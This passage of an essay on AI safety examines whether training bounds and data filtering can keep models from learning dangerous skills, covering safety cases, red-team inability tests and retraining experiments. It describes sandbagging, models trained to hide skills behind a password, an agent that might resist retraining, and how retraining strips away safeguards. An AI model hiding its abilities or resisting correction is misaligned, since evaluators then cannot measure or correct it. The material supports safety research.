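With a pretrained model, the developer has less control, because internet text contains many worked examples that combine skills. That probably explains why the Qwen3 models could solve so many chains of three before practising pairs. The failures also come from fairly small models, and some are only partial, so repeated attempts could overcome them.

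### Combining skills outside the model

A model that can't combine skills by itself may still combine them with help from other software. Developers usually run a language model inside a harness, a program that gives it instructions, runs its tool calls and selects its next input. A harness can divide a large task into small ones, send each to the model separately and put the answers together.

Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) tested several harness designs in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*. The most successful was the Recursive Language Model, which stores a long document outside the model. The model writes code that cuts the document into pieces, queries fresh copies of the model about each piece and combines their answers. Each copy gets a short, familiar question even when the whole task is unlike anything in training.

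The researchers trained Qwen3-30B on short tasks and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times as long. With this harness, its scores on the long tasks rose roughly in step with its scores on the short ones. Without a harness, the model often scored higher on the short tasks but improved less on the long ones.

The method also carried over to other subjects. A model that practised finding documents with a similar writing style got better at finding similar mathematics problems, and one that practised identifying opinions on Twitter got better at finding errors in transcripts of language models. The model could divide up both tasks in each pair in the same way. A domain bound on the training tasks would not have stopped this, because the model learned a way of organising work.

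Limiting the tools in training environments may not help much either. Zhang and colleagues trained another model, RLM-27B, in artificial environments where fake tools and fake copies of the model returned prepared answers. On eight difficult benchmarks with the real harness, it did 26.9% better on average than the model it started from and used about half as many tokens. An agent can therefore learn to use a tool well without access to the real one.

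A harness can also make long sequences more reliable. If an agent gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes 30 steps in a row only 4% of the time. Suppose the harness can check each step and allows up to three attempts at it. If the attempts are independent, each step now succeeds 99.9% of the time and the whole sequence 97% of the time. This requires a reliable check, which is easy to write for a program that either runs or crashes, but hard to write for an attempt to persuade someone.

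People who use a model can write their own harnesses and connect new tools after training. Ten tools allow 100,000 sequences of five calls, and an eleventh raises that to 161,051. The developer who set the bound may never see the new tool or the harness, and each request to the model may look harmless on its own.

### What would a bound have to exclude?

To keep a composite task out of reach, a developer has to withhold something that every way of doing it requires. Sometimes that is a single skill. Every version of the email scam requires sending messages, for example, so an agent that can't send any can't carry it out. But that agent would also be a poor office assistant. If an agent has 25 skills, removing one eliminates 22% of its six-step sequences, most of which are likely harmless.

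Removing a single skill is often not enough to prevent a dangerous task. Suppose an agent can do the task by combining skill A with B, A with C, or D with B. No skill appears in all three combinations, so the developer has to remove at least two, such as A and D.

Leaving a component skill out of the generated environments achieves little if the model learned it in pretraining, if a permitted task includes it as one step, or if a user can supply it with a tool. Exclusion is therefore most promising for rare, specialised skills that few permitted tasks involve, and least promising for tasks that combine common skills such as searching, writing, planning and running code. For those tasks, it is usually easier to withhold a resource the agent needs, such as an email account, a password or access to a laboratory. These restrictions have to stay in place for as long as people use the agent, whatever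 environments it trained in.

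## How can one test whether a bound has held?

A developer can find out which environments a generator produced by reading its code and records. To find out what the trained agent can do, the developer has to run experiments, then argue from a limited number of them to everything the agent might do in use. Engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power set out this kind of argument in a safety case, a document that uses evidence to argue that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use.

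### The claim a bound would support

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, evidence, and the arguments that connect them. Suppose a company trains a coding agent to repair small web applications, under a bound that excludes attacking them. The company might claim that the agent cannot break into a web server. Its evidence might include a list of the training environments and the agent's test results. In its argument, the company has to explain why an agent with that training and those results couldn't break in.

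*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) illustrates four kinds of argument with reasons to believe that a suspect won't steal a diamond. The suspect is a baby (inability), is in jail (control), doesn't steal (trustworthiness), or is vouched for by a credible head of security (deference).

Lee and colleagues similarly distinguish two kinds of limits on what a system can do. Some come from the design around the system, such as a missing internet connection or a short list of approved tools. Others are intrinsic to the system itself. A bound on training is meant to support a claim about intrinsic limits, even though a person designs the bound. Once training ends, the company's agent no longer runs in the generated environments and the bound doesn't restrict what it does, so if it can't attack a server, the reason has to be in the agent.

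Lee and colleagues also count a trained habit of refusing as an intrinsic limit. A test of a bound needs to separate refusal from inability, because an agent that refuses a task may be able to do it, and a few hundred steps of retraining can often remove the habit.

A record showing that the agent never practised attacks is evidence that it can't carry them out. It isn't proof, because the agent could have learned the skill from pretraining or from permitted tasks.

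Clymer and colleagues set out what an inability argument has to show:

1. A red team (people who play the part of an attacker) has listed ways in which the system could cause the harm.
2. For each way, the team has designed a safer proxy task that the system would have to be able to do.
3. The system fails the proxy tasks, even after training on them.
4. That training would have brought out the ability if it were there.
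5. The system will go on failing as it learns or as people modify it.
6. The red team is roughly as good at finding methods as real attackers, or the system itself, would be.

A bound on training gives the developer reason to expect the third point to hold, but the bound isn't on the list itself, and somebody still has to run the tests.

### Trying the excluded tasks

The simplest test is to give the agent the excluded tasks, or safe substitutes for them. For example, testers could describe a login system to the coding agent and ask it to find the weakness, rather than have it attack a real server. If it succeeds at this and at the other steps of an attack, the claim that the bound has held is doubtful, whatever the training records show.

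Testers should also run the same tasks on the model from before it trained in the generated environments. If the original model does equally well, the skill came from pretraining. If only the trained agent succeeds, training in the permitted environments either taught the skill or elicited an ability the model already had.

A failure is harder to interpret. The agent might succeed with a better prompt, or it might be hiding its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. It might also succeed only rarely. If an agent fails n independent attempts in a row, testers can say with 95% confidence only that its success rate is below about

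3 / n

so 300 failures put the rate below 1%. But if the rate is 1%, a user who makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success. To show that a user with N attempts has less than a 5% chance, testers need to see about 60N failures in a row. A user with 100 attempts would require about 6,000 from the testers, which is expensive when each one takes hours.

Clymer and colleagues recommend looking for a margin of safety by testing agents on easier versions of a task and on its separate parts. An agent that can't find a security hole even when testers point to the faulty line is probably far from being able to break into a server, while one that finds the hole and fails only at the last step leaves almost no margin.

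### Combining permitted skills

Testing skills one at a time can miss a harm that takes several steps, each of them permitted. Language models sometimes solve chains of tasks that they practised only in shorter pieces, so testers also need to try skills in combination.

Testers can't try every possibility, but they can start with a harm and work out which skills it would require. To steal customer records, for example, a coding agent might need to read documentation, send test requests, run code and search a database. Testers could ask it to use these skills together to retrieve a planted record from a practice application.

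Success at the excluded task would show that the permitted skills are enough for it. If the agent does every step reliably but fails at the whole task, it lacks the ability to combine the steps, which a little practice or a well-designed harness might supply.

### Allowing some further training

XLand's agent couldn't lead another player to a chosen place until it had about half an hour of extra training. Testing the agent only before that training would have missed how close it was to learning this.

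For this test, Clymer and colleagues prefer supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate people doing the task. Reinforcement learning gives weaker evidence when it fails, because it strengthens successful behaviour without directly teaching the agent how to find it.

The most useful result is how much training the agent needs to learn an excluded skill, such as attacking servers. Testers can give the same training to a copy of the original model that never entered the generated environments. If the bounded agent learns the skill in a tenth of the time, it had already learned most of what it needed from the permitted environments.

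The retraining can fail for reasons unrelated to ability. The demonstrations may be too few or show a method that doesn't suit the agent, and a very advanced agent might resist the training. Testers can check their procedure on a model that they know has the skill. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained language models to hide a skill unless the prompt contained a password, and found that a few good demonstrations often brought it back. If a procedure can't recover a skill that testers have hidden themselves, its failure on a real agent is only weak evidence that the agent lacks the skill.

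### Supplying tools and information

The coding agent may have trained without a search engine or a manual of known security holes, but its users will have both. Testers therefore need to repeat the excluded tasks with the tools and documents that users could supply. If the agent then succeeds, it failed earlier because it lacked a resource, and the protection lasts only as long as the developer can withhold that resource.

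Clymer and colleagues think a red team is unlikely to find the best software to put around a model. Asking models to reason step by step, for instance, greatly improved their abilities. Red-teaming therefore gives a minimum for what users might achieve. A developer can allow for better software by requiring a large safety margin, or can keep the model's weights secure so that it can withdraw the model later.

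Testers should also combine these conditions, since an agent that fails after retraining and fails with a search engine may succeed with both.

A new tool or an updated model can soon make test results out of date, yet when Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies of safety cases, no more than about a tenth linked their claims to monitoring after release. Many also compared a system with a baseline without saying what level of risk would be acceptable. To set such a level for a bound, testers would need to decide before the test how often an agent has to succeed at an excluded task to count as able to do it.

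A developer who overlooked a danger when writing the bound will probably overlook it again when choosing the tests. Clymer and colleagues suggest that outside experts write a "risk case" against the system, for regulators to read alongside the safety case. They took the idea from Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 report on the crash of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft.

Even good tests may be of limited use for very capable systems. Clymer and colleagues expect that an AI able to automate half of all cognitive work would have some dangerous abilities, such as earning money and copying itself online. A bound is meant to prevent this by keeping a capable system ignorant in one area, so the safety case for the bound has to show that this area can be separated from the rest of what the system learns.

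### A test for the search itself

All four tests examine a finished agent. Ecoffet and colleagues proposed a benchmark, selective discovery, that examines the search while it runs.

It uses the innovation engine, a 2015 system by Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Clune that bred pictures to fit the 1,000 categories of an image-recognition network. Its algorithm, MAP-Elites, keeps the best picture for each category, or niche, and makes new pictures by altering those. A new picture replaces the current one in any niche where it scores higher, even if its parent came from a very different niche.

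In the benchmark, the search receives lists of wanted and unwanted niches. It must reach a high score in every wanted niche without ever finding a picture that scores highly in an unwanted one. The designer can change only the incentives, by choosing which niches supply the parents. To get lighthouses but never rifles, for example, the designer might stop the search from breeding pictures of other long, thin objects. Ecoffet and colleagues wanted to know whether such avoidance is possible and what a given level of confidence in it would require.

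A network that scores each picture in 1,000 categories would suit a study of bounds because it would detect a rifle that appeared during a search for pictures of a lighthouse. A check against only the permitted categories would miss the rifle. Researchers could compare bounds by how many wanted niches the search fills under each one and how often an unwanted picture gets through.

They also suggested a simpler version, in which a search collects as many different robot behaviours as it can without ever trying one that hits a wall. This is hard because the search has to predict whether a behaviour will cause a crash before running it.

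This benchmark resembles the Avida experiments that penalised simple logic functions with mixed success. In both, the researchers know exactly what they want to keep out, whereas a developer who wants to exclude "manipulation" does not. The benchmark also wouldn't test the effects of retraining, because a picture can't learn after the search ends.

### Removing hazardous text

Experiments that remove dangerous material from a model's training data come closest to a measured test of a bound. Developers exclude a subject, train the model, and then test whether it learned the subject anyway.

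O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, leaving out biology text that might help someone make a biological weapon. Their software flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the main training data. The stricter filter removed all the flagged documents. In a milder version, a second program reviewed the flagged documents in the last phase of training and put the harmless ones back. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

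The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions on related but fairly harmless biology. Always picking the longest of the four answers would have scored 46%, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also created a test in which the model never saw the choices side by side, and the filtered models scored about the same as chance on it. The researchers found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

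Removing whole documents can discard useful text, such as the rest of a news article that has one dangerous paragraph. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. Their models were too small to have dangerous skills, so as a stand-in they tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving biology. They either left the medical words in the text without training the model to predict them, or replaced the words with a placeholder.

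The largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Removing whole documents had the same effect as cutting computing about thirtyfold. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. They did slightly worse in biology, which is closely related to medicine, and no worse in other subjects. A bound that permits software repair but excludes attacks would have many more skills close to its boundary.

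### How much retraining restores the ability?

O'Brien and colleagues retrained their models on text about the missing subjects. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on about 305 million tokens. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining, usually failed within a few hundred steps.

One of those safeguards is circuit breaking, which disrupts a finished model's internal processing of dangerous subjects. Retraining on Wikipedia text unrelated to biological weapons soon undid it, but didn't affect what the filtered models knew about the subject. Developers could use this kind of retraining as an inexpensive check on a bound, because a skill that returns after unrelated training was probably there all along.

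Still, 305 million tokens is only about 1/1,800 of the models' original training data. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one retraining run would cost about $50 in computing. The text could cost far more. O'Brien and colleagues note that the documents and test questions they used cost more than $200,000 to make, and they think genuinely dangerous material might be harder to obtain.

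Maiwald and colleagues ran the same kind of experiment on models that learn to fill in missing parts of proteins. They left viral proteins out of the training data, which made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but not others. Retraining on the excluded proteins then brought the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, back to the level of one trained on unfiltered data. This took 12 to 20 hours on a single H100 chip and cost $47 to $79. The safeguard was weak because the excluded data were easy to get.

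In Rathi and Radford's experiment, a 1.8-billion-parameter model that had learned medicine and then gone through a leading "unlearning" procedure needed one-thirteenth as much text to recover its medical ability as the model trained with placeholders. Larger filtered models needed less retraining as a share of their original training. Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite when their protein models relearned to fill in missing parts, so it is unclear whether filtering will become easier or harder to undo as models grow.

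### What the permitted data still taught

Maiwald and colleagues also measured how well their models predicted the effects of mutations. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, those trained without viral proteins still improved on viruses, by about 36% as much as the unfiltered models did. Some of that gain may have come from non-viral relatives of viral proteins, which this version of the filter left in, but the models clearly learned something about the excluded subject from their permitted training.

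The effect of filtering also varied widely between virus families. Filtering greatly reduced the largest model's accuracy on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, but hardly changed it on the family that includes influenza. Testers who looked only at the average across viruses might have concluded that the filter protected against all of them. A developer testing a bound should therefore report results for each excluded task separately.

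A model can also learn from the small amount of text that a filter misses. OpenAI trained GPT-2, released in 2019, on English web pages, but the pages contained occasional French phrases, and the model learned some basic French. Rathi and Radford found that even a small rise in a filter's error rate made it much less effective. They could compensate by filtering more aggressively, but this also removed some useful text. They warn that much larger models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that remain. An environment generator with a weak bound could cause the same problem by occasionally producing a forbidden task.

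O'Brien and colleagues went further and tried to teach their models false biology. They had another model rewrite the dangerous documents to include errors, then added these versions to the training data. This often improved the filtered models' scores on the dangerous subjects. The researchers suspect that the false documents made the models better at guessing answers to biology questions. Their result suggests that training an agent in a distorted version of reality may not contain it.

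### When the prompt supplies the facts

Filtering protected much less when the model could look things up. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a question about each of 1,000 biology paper abstracts. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert who hadn't read the abstract and easy for one who had. The filtered models answered well with the abstract in the prompt, so they could still read and use the facts they lacked.

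Circuit breaking made the models worse at using the abstracts, so it worked well alongside filtering. But no combination of safeguards withstood retraining combined with an abstract in the prompt. A developer who tested each separately would have missed this.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right passage could often read it without the model's help. They also see a use for the weakness. A company that keeps its model on its own servers could let only trusted users connect it to a database of sensitive biology. The gap in the model's knowledge would then be backed by a limit on access, the kind of limit that Lee and colleagues attribute to design.

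### Attempts to hold back one skill

Several developers have tried to keep a released model weak in one area. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells out of its training data. In 2025, other researchers retrained it on those genomes and improved some of its potentially dangerous abilities. Maiwald and colleagues point out that nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done without the filter, so it is unclear how much of the lost ability came back. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several leading AI companies had mentioned filtering harmful text, but none had said precisely what it removed or how it checked the results.

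Anthropic said it had experimented with ways to "differentially reduce" Claude Opus 4.7's cyber skills during training, ITPro reported in April 2026. It had just restricted access to Mythos Preview, whose cyber abilities had worried the company, and wanted to test new safeguards on a less capable model.

*Opus 4.7 Part 1*, thezvi's commentary on the documents that Anthropic published with the model, reports that Opus 4.7 is more capable than Opus 4.6 overall but about the same in cyber skills. This comparison is more useful than one with Mythos, which is stronger than Opus 4.7 in general as well as in cyber skills. The result is what one would expect if Anthropic's attempt to limit cyber skills had worked, but the new training might simply have favoured other skills. To find out which, Anthropic would need to compare Opus 4.7 with a copy trained in the same way but without the attempt.

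The company also released the model with software that detects and blocks high-risk requests. In Clymer and colleagues' terms, the company relied partly on control and didn't need to show that the model couldn't attack anything.

### Missing facts and missing practice

Unlike filtering, which removes facts, a bound on environments removes opportunities to practise. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for scientific knowledge because precise facts come from a small share of documents. They contrast this with toxic language, which requires no precise knowledge. Other researchers who filtered toxic text found that doing so sometimes made models easier to manipulate. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise finds filtering more effective against broad areas of knowledge than against narrower behaviours.

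Many of the skills a bound would exclude are more like behaviours than facts. An agent can practise planning, persuading and looking for faults in almost any difficult environment, so removing a small set of tasks would not exclude these skills. A bound on them will probably do worse than a data filter when testers give the agent the excluded tasks and combinations of permitted ones.

The agent might do better when testers supply information, because a prompt can provide a missing fact. But a prompt can't replace a thousand attempts at steering a difficult conversation. If the agent lacks practice, even a search engine may not help it much.

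A bound might be easier or harder to undo by retraining than a data filter. Undoing a filter requires finding or writing the missing text, which may be expensive, while undoing a bound requires environments with a reliable check for success. Practice exercises of this kind are already public for computer attacks, and a person with access to the environment generator could change its bound and use it to make more.

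The two methods also act at different times, since a filter is applied before pretraining and a bound is usually applied after it. *Absolute Zero* and similar studies started with ordinary pretrained models, so their results can't show how a bound would affect a model that also lacked the facts a filter removes.

A developer could find out by training four versions of a model, one with the filter, one with the bound, one with both and one with neither, and giving each version all four tests. If the skill disappeared only from the version with both restrictions, either facts or practice would be enough to produce it, and the developer would have to remove both. If the filter alone removed the skill, the bound would be adding little.

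Computer security would be the most informative subject for this experiment. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as unresolved whether filtering can limit a dangerous skill closely tied to a useful one, such as attack and defence in security, and whether dangerous skills can arise from harmless data. The experiment would normally require pretraining two models from scratch, but the methods in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) might save one of those runs. They produce several versions of a model, each with different abilities, from a single training run. In the paper's experiments, these versions closely matched the abilities of models trained on filtered data.
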